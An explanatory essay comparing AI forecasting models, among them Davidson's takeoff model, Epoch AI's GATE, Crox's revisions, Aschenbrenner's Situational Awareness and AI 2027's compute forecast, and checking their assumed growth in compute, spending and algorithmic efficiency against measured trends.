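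Human investment alone would take about 12 years to cross the gap in the full model, and automation cuts this to about 5. Davidson found nearly the same ratio with a much simpler calculation. If progress speeds up in proportion to 1/*x*, where *x* is now the share of tasks left to people, crossing the last 80% of the distance takes 0.8²/2, or 0.32 units of time, compared with 0.8 at constant speed. The ratio is 2.5, so most of the speed-up follows from the assumption that each automated task brings the next one sooner.

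### Results

Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from ranges he considered plausible. The table gives the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, along with his personal estimate, which adjusts for what the model leaves out.

| | 10th | 50th | 90th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of takeoff, simulations | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Years of takeoff, Davidson's own estimate | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |
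| Year when AI could automate all cognitive tasks | 2029 | 2043 | 2100 or later |
| The same, with a median requirement of about 10³¹ FLOP | 2027 | 2033 | 2054 |

The simulated takeoffs are shorter than the central case's 5 years, partly because Davidson discarded inputs implying that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy. This left a median gap of 3.3 orders of magnitude instead of 4. His personal range is wider because he gave some weight to a sudden jump in ability and to delays in putting AI to work. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the page that accompanies the interactive version, gives a median date of 2045 and a median takeoff of 3.6 years, without explaining the difference from the report.

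In Davidson's comparison, Cotra's forecast has a median of 2053, ten years later than Davidson's own median with the same distribution of compute requirements. He attributes about 6 years of the difference to AI's contribution to research and economic growth, and only about 2 to faster growth in spending on training runs. The seven inputs he found most important for takeoff speed do not include any spending growth rate. The compute requirement ranked first and the effective FLOP gap second.

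That ranking makes sense given how he modeled spending. Spending can increase the largest run's share of chips by 10 to 100 times, but the median compute requirement was a trillion times the size of the largest run in 2022. Better algorithms and chips, along with research done by AI, have to make up most of the difference.

### Results that look backwards

In Davidson's model, a wider gap between the requirements for partial and full automation slows takeoff but makes AGI arrive sooner. He kept the requirement for full automation fixed, so a wider gap means a lower requirement for partial automation. Useful AI then arrives earlier, attracts money earlier and has longer to speed up research. He concluded that AGI could fail to arrive by 2060 only if the requirement for full automation were very high and the gap narrow.

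The result depends on which end of the gap the forecaster holds fixed. Someone with a firm view of how much compute useful AI needs, but no idea how much AGI needs, should add the gap to the lower figure, so a wider gap means a later AGI. Davidson listed this reading in his strongest case for a slow takeoff. It seems more natural as AI approaches the 20% point, because forecasters can observe that threshold but can only guess at the one for AGI.

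The model also implies a very large number of AI workers. If a developer spreads a training run of 10³⁶ effective FLOP over four months, or about 10⁷ seconds, the chips perform 10²⁹ operations a second. That is enough to run 10 trillion copies of an AGI if each needs 10¹⁶ operations a second. Davidson inferred that developers could use some of this surplus to let a weaker AI think for longer. He cited an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and choosing the best improved scores as much as using a model 30 times larger. Including this trade-off brings his central date forward by about 5 years.

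The projected growth in world output is the least believable part of the model. In the median simulation, output doubles every 8.4 years when full automation is five years away, every 2.4 years when it is two years away, and about every 8 months in the last year. Davidson considered these rates too high because companies in the model deploy AI as soon as it is capable. Slower adoption would delay the economic effects, and it would also delay full automation by reducing the extra money for training.

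A more basic problem is that no company in the model decides whether a training run will pay for itself. Davidson acknowledged that he had not modelled the incentives to invest and had made "hacky assumptions" about spending before and after the trigger. A company that expects large profits might spend heavily long before AI automates 3% or 6% of tasks. Companies that can't capture much of the value they create might struggle to raise money even after everyone has noticed it.

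### GATE

In Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, *GATE* (2025), a single planner makes every investment decision for the world economy. The planner divides each year's output between consumption and investment to maximize total consumption over time, counting later consumption for less.

The planner can invest in chips, chip factories and data centres, in research on hardware and software, or in ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. Expanding quickly costs extra. The planner then splits the available compute between training, which widens the range of tasks AI can do, and running AI "digital workers". Their work raises output, part of which the planner reinvests. The planner therefore spends to increase future consumption rather than a company's profit. In the basic version, the planner also knows in advance how much compute is needed for automation.

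Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the model's best investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI would capture much of that under full automation, so reaching it slightly sooner can justify enormous spending now. Epoch AI's announcement of the model gives 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, for the default settings, and calls this unrealistic.

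According to the announcement, investing more than 10% of world output in compute would be roughly a 50-fold increase over the level at the time. GATE's planner makes that increase at the start, before AI earns much. Under Davidson's assumption that compute spending grows 19% a year relative to world output, it takes more than 20 years. Once investment reaches 24% of output, it can rise at most about fourfold further relative to the economy, so later growth in compute has to come from better chips, better algorithms and a larger economy.

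Optional settings make the planner more cautious. One, which assumes that developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, barely changes the 2025 investment figure. Adding an even chance that AI can never automate more than 30% of tasks lowers investment to about 15% of world output, still many times what anyone was spending. Potlogea and Ho suggest that actual spending may be lower because investors fear regulation or new taxes, doubt that robots can do physical work cheaply, or follow one another. They also accept that investors may see something the model leaves out.

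They nevertheless treat the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. Actual investment was the only quantity anyone could check at the time, and the model's figure was off by about a factor of a hundred. An error that large could equally mean that the model gives its planner too much certainty about the returns.

With its default settings, GATE also predicts that the world economy will grow 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The hosts of the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* reacted to this number with disbelief. Epoch AI does not present the model's predictions as its own forecasts and recommends using them for qualitative lessons, for example that growth accelerates long before full automation. Even with all the cautious settings on, including one that prevents displaced workers from moving to other tasks, the model's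 world economy grows 12% a year once AI has automated 40% of tasks.

The economist Ben Golub reviewed the paper for Epoch AI and praised its treatment of technology, including its assumption that new chips improve only the computers that contain them while a better algorithm improves every computer. He disagreed outright only with the idea that an economy accumulates digital workers. In his view it accumulates algorithms, software and specialised machines, which run AI workers as needed. He considered the planner a reasonable starting point, although it limits the policy questions economists can study with the model. In theory, a planner and a competitive market choose the same investment if markets are complete and research has no side effects on others. AI research does affect others, by spreading useful knowledge and by creating risks for them. Golub added that companies in a winner-takes-all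 market may overinvest to secure a monopoly. Real spending could therefore be above or below the planner's level. He considered it a significant limitation that GATE fixes how strongly people and AI complement each other, because he expected that relationship to change as AI improves.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who also reviewed the paper, thought GATE was better than Davidson's model at handling how earnings from automation pay for new chip factories. But he found its assumptions about research so restrictive that they amounted to ignoring AI that is faster or better than people. GATE's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his own median expectation. He expects AI to transform research, so the model's AI progress seemed too slow to him, even though its economic growth seemed far too fast to the podcast's hosts.

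Greenblatt also noted that GATE does not separately account for the compute developers use on experiments, which he believed exceeded what they used for either training or serving customers. If he is right, a given budget buys a smaller training run than the model implies.

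## How have the assumed rates held up, and what do the models say once corrected?

Developers have increased effective compute much faster than Cotra and Davidson assumed. Training compute for the largest language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, and a common estimate for algorithmic progress is 3x a year, for combined growth of about 15x a year. Davidson's model started from growth of 2.5x to 3.5x a year. When John Crox re-ran that model in 2025 with measured growth rates, its date for full automation moved from 2040 to late 2034. When he also lowered the compute requirement, the date moved to late 2028.

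### Measured growth since 2020

Estimates of the growth in training compute have changed little as data has accumulated. In 2022 Epoch AI estimated that training compute for notable models published since 2010 had grown by a factor of 4 a year. In 2024 it recommended a factor of 4 to 5, having found that range for notable models, frontier models, top language models and the largest models of leading companies. Its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used 4.6. Its current estimate for frontier language models is 5, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6.

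The growth rate of spending depends on what the estimate counts, ranging from a factor of 2.4 a year for the amortised cost of a run to 3.5 for the cost of training in Epoch AI's latest figures. The purchase price of the hardware in the largest training cluster has grown by a factor of about 3 a year. Epoch AI reports that total spending on compute, which also covers experiments and serving customers, is growing by a factor of 4 a year at Anthropic and 3 at OpenAI.

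Hardware has also improved faster than expected. FLOP per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023, compared with 1.32 in Cotra's forecast and about 1.26 in Davidson's. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. Dividing that by the growth in FLOP per dollar suggests that spending on AI chips is growing by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Davidson expected spending to grow by a factor of 1.25 a year even after governments and companies recognized AI's value, although his figure covered all chips.

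### Two forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI's 2022 projection for the largest training run of 2025 had a median of 7.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and an upper bound of 1.4 × 10²⁶. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly six times the median and nearly four times the upper bound. If the projected values are for January and are extrapolated to July, Grok 4's compute is still about 3.3 times the median and above the upper bound.

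Growth of 5 times a year instead of 4 compounds to a 2.2-fold difference over three and a half years, which explains about two-thirds of the 3.3-fold gap on a logarithmic scale. The projection also started too low. It implies a largest run of about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the beginning of 2022, half of Davidson's estimate for the largest run of that year.

The projection looks better as a forecast of the compute used to train the best models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) points out that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Three times GPT-4's compute is 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly below the projected median. Threefold growth over that period is one doubling every 19 months, about the pace before 2010. Some larger models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly beat smaller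 ones from competing companies.

Cotra's other 2025 figure, a training run costing $1 billion, was too high. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million and took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or about $2 per chip-hour. The estimate is uncertain because it starts from what xAI disclosed about Grok 3 and relies on an assumption about how much bigger Grok 4's run was. GPT-4.5 probably cost slightly less.

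Cotra was nevertheless almost right about the amount of compute, because two errors cancelled. Grok 4 cost half what she had forecast, but its figures work out to about 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, 2.5 times her 2020 assumption for 2025, so it used slightly more compute than she had expected. Her 2022 price estimate would have made the forecast much worse, because at 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, a billion-dollar run would be nearly eight times the size of Grok 4.

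Davidson's projected spending on the largest training run was too low. It rose from $10 million in 2022 to $4 billion in 2030, which implies about $140 million in mid-2025, less than a third of Grok 4's cost.

Cotra's guess that a whole project costs 2 to 10 times as much as its final training run has held up fairly well. According to Epoch AI, final runs made up 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. Total research compute therefore cost about 10, 8 and 4 times as much as the final runs. These ratios cover whole companies working on several models at once, so they are only a rough check on a single project.

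### How fast do algorithms improve?

The figure of 3 times a year comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which also found that algorithms for language models had improved faster than those in other areas of software. Its interval widened from 2 to 6 times a year to 1.5 to 64 times a year after the data was updated.

Other estimates are mostly higher. Epoch AI's February 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists several, including one of 16 times a year and another of 6 times, which rises to 20 with a different fitting method. The essay's author, who also worked on the original estimate, has a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. That guess includes gains from post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model after it has learned to predict text.

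One way to estimate the rate is to pick a test score and measure how quickly the training compute needed to reach it falls. Another is to fit an equation that relates scores to compute and release dates. Both methods need a test that stays useful for years and the training compute of many models. Usable data is scarce, so a single pair of models can give an absurd answer. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute, which would naively imply a fivefold improvement every month.

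The essay also questions whether new algorithms are responsible for most of the gain. Developers now filter their training text, generate some of it with other models and buy specialised data, and better data could account for much of the improvement. Some algorithms also help more as training runs grow. A study led by Hans Gundlach found that the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, five orders of magnitude beyond the largest run in the study, the advantage exceeds 20,000-fold, equivalent to growth of 2.23 times a year.

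*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that five smaller innovations in the same study together give less than a 1.5-fold gain, and gives a rough guess that tricks the study ignored might add another factor of 2. If most efficiency gains do come from a few algorithms that improve with scale, algorithmic progress will slow when growth in training compute does, so forecasters could not extend the two growth rates independently.

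### Crox's corrections to Davidson's model

Crox made two changes to Davidson's interactive model. The first was to replace its growth rates with Epoch AI's figures, a factor of 4 to 5 a year for training compute and 3 a year for algorithms. Effective compute then grows about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original settings.

The model has no single setting for either rate, so Crox adjusted the inputs that produce them:

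- He raised the growth in the share of the world's chips that goes to the largest run. He left total spending on chips alone, because the AI boom had not yet done much to increase chip production. Raising its growth after the trigger from 19% to 40% a year would have brought takeoff forward by only about four months.
- He raised the growth in chip research until hardware efficiency improved 35% to 60% a year.
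- He kept Davidson's assumption that each doubling of research input yields 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency, and raised the growth of the input to 2.4 times a year. This gives 2.4^1.25, or about 3.

With these rates and the original compute requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP, the model's date for full economic automation moves from 2040 to late 2034.

Crox also changed the estimate of how far AI had already come. He judged that late-2024 systems, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, with a plausible range of 1% to 10%. Part of his evidence came from METR, an organisation that measures how well AI systems work on their own. The late-2024 systems scored about as well on METR's research-engineering tasks as human experts working for four hours. Crox acknowledged that converting such scores into a percentage of all research tasks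 was a matter of judgement.

He estimated the effective compute of those systems at about 10²⁷ FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms. Davidson had assumed that automating 100% of tasks takes about six orders of magnitude more compute than automating 1%. Starting from 2.5% on that scale, he calculated that full automation would require 2 × 10³² FLOP, 5,000 times less than Davidson's figure. With the original growth rates, this change alone moves the date to 2032.

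| Version of the model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original interactive model | 2040 |
| Measured growth rates | late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Changing the growth rates and lowering the requirement together save about two years less than the sum of their separate effects, because faster growth saves less time when the requirement is lower. Crox attributed about half of the total change to the growth rates, which is right if they are changed first, when they save between five and six years. If the requirement is lowered first, changing the growth rates saves only three or four more years.

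The estimate of current automation is the weaker of the two corrections. Crox acknowledged that a figure of 0.25% or 15% would change the results substantially. His estimate of 10²⁷ FLOP is also shaky, because he inferred the size of the closed models from what developers charge to use them.

### The slowdown Crox added, and why his mean is 2030

Crox did not think compute could keep growing at the measured rate. After about 2030, the next generation of models would need data centres costing hundreds of billions of dollars for training, and about as much again to serve customers. He reduced the growth in training compute by hand, from 4 times a year to 3.25 for models of the 2025 generation, 3 in 2027, 2.75 in 2028 and 2.5 in 2030. He called this "hacky" but thought it fitted the data centres that companies had announced. By 2030 the largest run would be roughly a fifth of the size it would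 reach with steady fourfold growth. He also slowed algorithmic progress from 3 times a year to about 2.25 by the early 2030s, in case the pool of good researchers grew more slowly.

The interactive model does not allow such fine adjustments, so he worked out the scenarios in a spreadsheet. The spreadsheet left out AI's contribution to research until about a year before full automation, when he added it by hand.

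| | Aggressive | Central | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks that 2024 systems could automate | 10% | 2.5% | 1% |
| Gap between 1% and 100% automation (orders of magnitude) | 4.5 | 6 | 8 |
| Growth in training compute | no slowdown | 4 times a year, falling to 2.5 | 4 times a year, falling to 1.5 |
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | 3 times a year | 3 times a year, falling to 2.25 | 1.5 times a year |
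| Full automation | 2026 | 2027–28 | 2035 |

Crox's mean date is 2030, about the average of the three scenarios. It is later than the central scenario's date because the conservative scenario is at least seven years behind the central one, while the aggressive one is only a year or two ahead. Crox was writing in early 2025, so the aggressive scenario could hardly have been much earlier. The slowdown in the central scenario has little effect on the mean, since that scenario still reaches full automation by the end of 2028.

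The aggressive scenario has almost certainly failed already. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Crox later agreed with a reader that data centres would very likely cost more than his scenarios assumed. He had assumed the final training run would use about half of a company's compute budget, but GPT-4.5 seemed to have used closer to 5% of OpenAI's. He concluded that his cost figures could not show whether a scenario was affordable.

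### Did only the algorithmic forecast fail?

In a February 2026 retrospective, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten used Crox's work to explain why Cotra's forecast came out about twenty years too late. He thinks Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and FLOP per dollar but far too low on algorithmic progress, which they assumed was 30% a year when it was 200%. In his account, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold.

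Alexander's 3.6 and Crox's 2.5 apply to different versions of the old assumptions. The table gives yearly growth factors calculated from each forecast's inputs. Cotra's algorithmic rate is for the medium-horizon anchor.

| | Cotra, 2020–25 | Cotra, 2025–40 | Davidson's report, 2022–30 | Davidson's interactive model, until about 2029 | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 4.0 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.4 to 3.5 |
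| FLOP per dollar | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | about 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Training compute | 5.3 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 5 |
| Algorithms | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 3 |
| Effective compute | 7.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 15 |

Crox's 2.5 is the growth rate in the interactive model until the largest run reaches its maximum share of the world's chips. Alexander's 3.6 probably comes from the pre-2030 assumptions in Davidson's written report, which multiply to about 3.5 and include algorithmic progress of about 30% a year. It could instead be a slip, because Alexander gives the same number for the measured growth in training compute, excluding algorithmic progress. That measured figure is below Epoch AI's interval of 4 to 6, so his total of 10.7 is lower than Epoch AI's current figures imply.

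Alexander's view that Cotra and Davidson were both close on spending fits Cotra's figures up to 2025 but not her later ones. She expected training compute to grow by a factor of 5.3 a year from 2020 to 2025, and it grew by about 5, so the entire shortfall in effective compute came from algorithms. After 2025 her rate drops to 1.8, and if the measured trend continues, that will be a larger error than the one on algorithms. Davidson's interactive model underestimated training compute and algorithmic progress by about the same factor.

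Alexander also lists the length of training runs as a factor that both forecasters ignored. Training time has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. But Cotra's spending figure already accounts for longer runs, because it is the price of all the computation in a run.

He attributes the error in the algorithmic-progress estimate to Cotra's evidence, which came from an easy task, matching AlexNet's score on ImageNet. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the improvements, and hard ones, such as improving the best language models.

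Alexander claims that correcting the algorithmic rate alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones. On the simplified version of her path, this is true only if her ceilings on algorithmic progress are also removed. The table shows when the medium-horizon anchor becomes affordable and what the training run would cost. The last two rows start from Grok 4 and assume its cost grows by a factor of 3.5 each year.

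| Change to Cotra's path | Year affordable | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2044 | $360 billion |
| Algorithms improve 3 times a year, ceiling kept | 2044 | $360 billion |
| Algorithms improve 3 times a year, no ceiling | mid-2032 | $10 billion |
| Training compute grows 5 times a year | late 2033 | $14 trillion |
| Both faster rates, no ceiling | late 2029 | $120 billion |

The faster rate of algorithmic progress doesn't change the forecast date if the ceiling on total gains stays in place. Removing the ceiling brings the date forward by almost twelve years, but algorithms must then become about a million times more efficient between 2020 and 2032, ten times the highest ceiling Cotra allowed for any anchor. Correcting training compute alone brings the date forward nearly as far, but no one could pay for the training run. Alexander therefore has a good case that algorithms matter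 most, though this depends on a much larger total gain than anyone has measured.

Alexander is less accurate about Crox's result. He writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers, but those numbers alone gave late 2034. The rest of the shift to 2030 came from Crox's estimate of how much research AI could already automate.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes Alexander's claim that no new paradigm has appeared. It attributes much of the recent speed-up to test-time compute, the computation a model uses to produce each answer. GPT-5's training run was probably less than ten times the size of GPT-4's, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times more compute than the one before. One reader replied that the change gave the field about two years of progress at little cost but would soon become expensive, because every hard answer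 costs more. The two-year estimate fits Epoch AI's essay on software progress, which puts the efficiency gain from early reasoning models at about tenfold on two benchmarks. Algorithms improving threefold a year would take 2.1 years to deliver that gain. Cotra's framework can count such a gain as algorithmic progress after the fact, but a steady halving time would not have predicted its date.

### Training runs without public figures

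The best models no longer have to come from the largest training runs, which makes recent growth in training compute harder to measure. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue OpenAI's earlier pattern, but Epoch AI thinks it probably used less than GPT-4.5. New post-training methods let OpenAI reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute, but it lacked the time and spare compute to apply them to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Total development compute probably still rose, since OpenAI's spending on research compute was on track to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

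Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, but Grok 4 is still the largest run in Epoch AI's summary of its data. If training compute had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, the largest run of November 2026 would use about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP and cost about $2.6 billion. In Poleg's series, no run by July 2026 cost more than hundreds of millions of dollars. Either growth has slowed or the series lacks the largest recent runs, and there isn't enough public data to tell which.

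Even a published total might not be comparable with older ones. A developer can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and the usual estimates leave out the compute that went into the larger model. The smaller model then appears to need little training compute, and the difference looks like algorithmic progress.

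## What compute growth do the scenario forecasts assume?

The best-known scenario forecasts of 2024 to 2026 assume that compute at the leading AI company will grow about threefold a year until some point between 2027 and 2030, then more slowly. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) projects that the largest training cluster will grow 3.2-fold a year until 2030. *AI 2027* (April 2025) projects that the leading company's compute will grow 3.4-fold a year until the end of 2027. The AI Futures Model (December 2025), from some of the same writers, projects growth of roughly twofold a year in 2030, falling to 1.25-fold by 2058.

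These forecasts predict that AI will be able to do the work of AI researchers or programmers sometime between 2027 and the early 2030s. Forecasters have since moved the dates by several years in both directions, mostly for reasons other than compute.

### Half an order of magnitude a year

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, counted orders of magnitude of effective compute, as Cotra and Davidson had done. He used Epoch AI's estimates to conclude that training compute was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or doubling every 7 months. He put algorithmic progress at about the same rate, so effective compute would grow about tenfold a year. He expected further gains from letting models use tools and work through problems step by step, but he didn't assign these a fixed yearly rate.

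Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* extrapolates from past growth in effective compute instead of estimating a compute requirement from the brain. Effective compute had grown by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023, and he compared the change in ability to the difference between a preschooler and a bright high-school student. He expected another 3 to 6 orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, with a best guess of about 5, and argued that a second jump of that size could plausibly produce a model able to do an AI researcher's job. This last step is the weakest in the argument, because the compute trend doesn't show how much ability another five orders of magnitude would add.

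He projects the size of the largest training cluster (the chips linked together to train one model) in H100-equivalents. One H100, Nvidia's leading chip in 2023, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

| Year | Chips in the largest cluster (H100-equivalents) | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 megawatts |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 megawatts |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 gigawatt |
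| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 gigawatts |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 gigawatts |

The cluster's cost rises about 2,000-fold in eight years, or 2.6-fold a year, which implies that computation per dollar grows only 1.2-fold a year. Epoch AI has measured growth of 1.49-fold a year since 2023. At that rate the 2030 cluster would cost roughly $200 billion, although buildings and power supplies would not get cheaper as fast as chips.

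Aschenbrenner thought all the sources of growth would weaken around 2030. He thought a trillion-dollar cluster was close to the most anyone could pay for, and expected spending to grow only about 2% a year after that. Chips had improved faster than Moore's law because designers specialised them for AI and switched to less precise arithmetic, both of which they can do only once. Algorithms would keep improving, but more slowly, because research budgets and staff could not keep multiplying. He concluded that AGI would either arrive during this burst of growth or probably take much longer.

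If spending grows 2% a year, FLOP per dollar improves at Cotra's rate, and algorithmic progress continues at half its present rate, effective compute grows by about 0.38 orders of magnitude a year after 2030, down from 1 before. AGI would then arrive in 2029 if it needs six orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-4, in late 2032 if it needs eight, and in 2043 if it needs twelve. A forecaster who spreads probability evenly over those requirements will put the most likely year before 2030, even if the median is much later. Aschenbrenner claimed only that the most likely year was in this decade, and accepted that people could disagree about the median.

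Aschenbrenner's growth rate for training compute was a little low for the first few years. At half an order of magnitude a year from GPT-4, training compute would have reached 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, which was trained with 5 × 10²⁶. His rate for algorithmic progress, 3.2-fold a year, nearly matches Epoch AI's estimate of 3-fold.

### AI 2027 counts chips

AI 2027 is a month-by-month scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research and builds superintelligent AI by the end of 2027. Dean (2025) supplied the compute figures in *Compute Forecast*. He estimated how many AI chips the world could make, what share the leading company would get and how much of that share it would use for training. He did not extend the trend in training runs.

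He expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, or about 2.25-fold a year. That is the product of two rates:

- **Better chips, 1.35-fold a year.** Dean used Epoch AI's historical trend and checked it against Nvidia's plans. He projected that Nvidia's Rubin chip would be six times as fast as the H100. After he removed the part that came from using 2.4 times as much silicon, 2.5-fold remained over three years, which is 1.36-fold a year.
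- **More chips, 1.65-fold a year.** Dean expected two steps in manufacturing to limit output: connecting the processor to its memory, and making the fast memory itself. Suppliers planned to expand both about 1.6-fold a year. He thought they would manage a doubling, as they had beaten that pace in 2024, and took off a factor of 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make.

Dean did not expect a shortage of silicon wafers, the discs that chips are cut from, before 2028. AI chips had used at most 3% of the relevant production lines at TSMC in 2023. After 2027, he thought wafers would limit chip production, and its growth would fall from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. With chips still improving 1.35-fold a year, the total computing power of each year's chips would grow 1.7-fold annually.

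Dean modeled the leading company on OpenAI. He estimated that it had 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2024 and projected that it would have 20% at the end of 2027, because fast-growing revenue would let AI developers outbid other buyers. Since the company's share grows 1.5-fold a year while the world's AI compute grows 2.25-fold, the company's compute grows 3.4-fold a year.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
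|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips made that year (million H100-equivalents) | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| World stock at the end of the year (million) | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |
| Leading company's average use (million) | 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| Leading company's spending on compute | $5.4 billion | $12.5 billion | $30 billion | $120 billion |

Spending in the table grows 2.8-fold a year on average. Dean's separate cost projection differs slightly, at $40 billion in 2026 and $100 billion in 2027.

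### From the company's chips to its training runs

The size of each training run in the scenario follows from the table above. During training of a model called Agent-1, the world has 18 million H100-equivalents. The leading company has 9% of them and uses 40% of its share for training, or about 650,000. If these run for eight months at 30% of their peak speed, they perform 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

| Model | Training period | Training compute (FLOP) |
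|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | October 2024 to May 2025 | 10²⁷ |
| Agent-1 | July 2025 to February 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| Agent-2 | April 2026 to March 2027 | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Agent-3 | March to August 2027 | 10²⁸ more |
| Agent-4 | August to December 2027 | 10²⁸ more |

In AI 2027, training compute grows 20-fold in the 22 months from Agent-0 to Agent-2, or about fivefold a year. The scenario derives this rate from chip supply, and it matches the rate Epoch AI measured. Growth then slows sharply. Agent-3 and Agent-4 each continue training the previous model, and together they double the total in nine months. The company has plenty of new chips in 2027, but it cuts the share of its compute used for training runs from 40% to 20% and raises the share for research experiments from 6% to 35%.

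By that point the scenario's speed no longer depends on growth in training compute. In Dean's table, AI multiplies the pace of AI research fourfold in early 2027, fiftyfold in the third quarter and 2,000-fold in the fourth. If algorithms normally improve by half an order of magnitude a year, a fiftyfold speed-up brings an order of magnitude every two weeks. The company's growing stock of chips adds half an order of magnitude in a year. Dean considered his estimates of production and ownership fairly well informed and independent of the scenario, but described the later ones, on how the company uses its compute, as exploratory.

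The forecast for the leading company's total compute has done well so far. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) reports that OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data centres in 2025 and expected a "low double-digit" number in 2027. Dean had projected 10. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, which is more than either of Dean's figures. Compute also seems to have become concentrated at least as fast as Dean expected. He estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 11% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports 20–30% for 2025.

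Training runs have fallen behind the forecast. Grok 4, the largest known run, used half as much compute as Agent-0 and came out two months after Agent-0's training ended. If compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, runs would reach the size of Agent-1 in November 2026, nine months late, and no developer has disclosed a run that large. Dean assumed that training takes 40% of a company's compute, while Epoch AI found that final runs made up about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because Dean's includes large-scale failed and experimental runs, but a gap that wide would explain how a company can have as many chips as projected without having trained a model of the projected size.

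### What happened to the slowdown in AI 2027's dates

The scenario's timelines supplement used two methods to forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This is an AI that does the work of a company's best programmers faster and more cheaply. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the two methods' medians as 2027 and 2028.

Dean's slowdown begins at about the same time, so it could hardly affect those medians. It matters for the later half of the distribution, where the remaining progress has to come in years of slower growth. That half received less attention than the scenario's title. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The year 2027 was close to the single year they thought most likely, but several newspapers later compared it with a new median as if it had been a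 median too.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which supports a later scenario about Europe, started from Dean's 2025 projections and lowered them. Those projections had reached 435 gigawatts of AI compute by 2030. Europe 2031 has yearly growth falling from about 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold by 2031, in line with what AI 2027's forecasters were about to publish.

### From brains to time horizons

Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that by 2025 AI systems could do enough useful work that extrapolating their performance gave better evidence about the compute requirement than comparing them with the human brain. They used the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. The time horizon METR measures on programming tasks had been doubling every few months.

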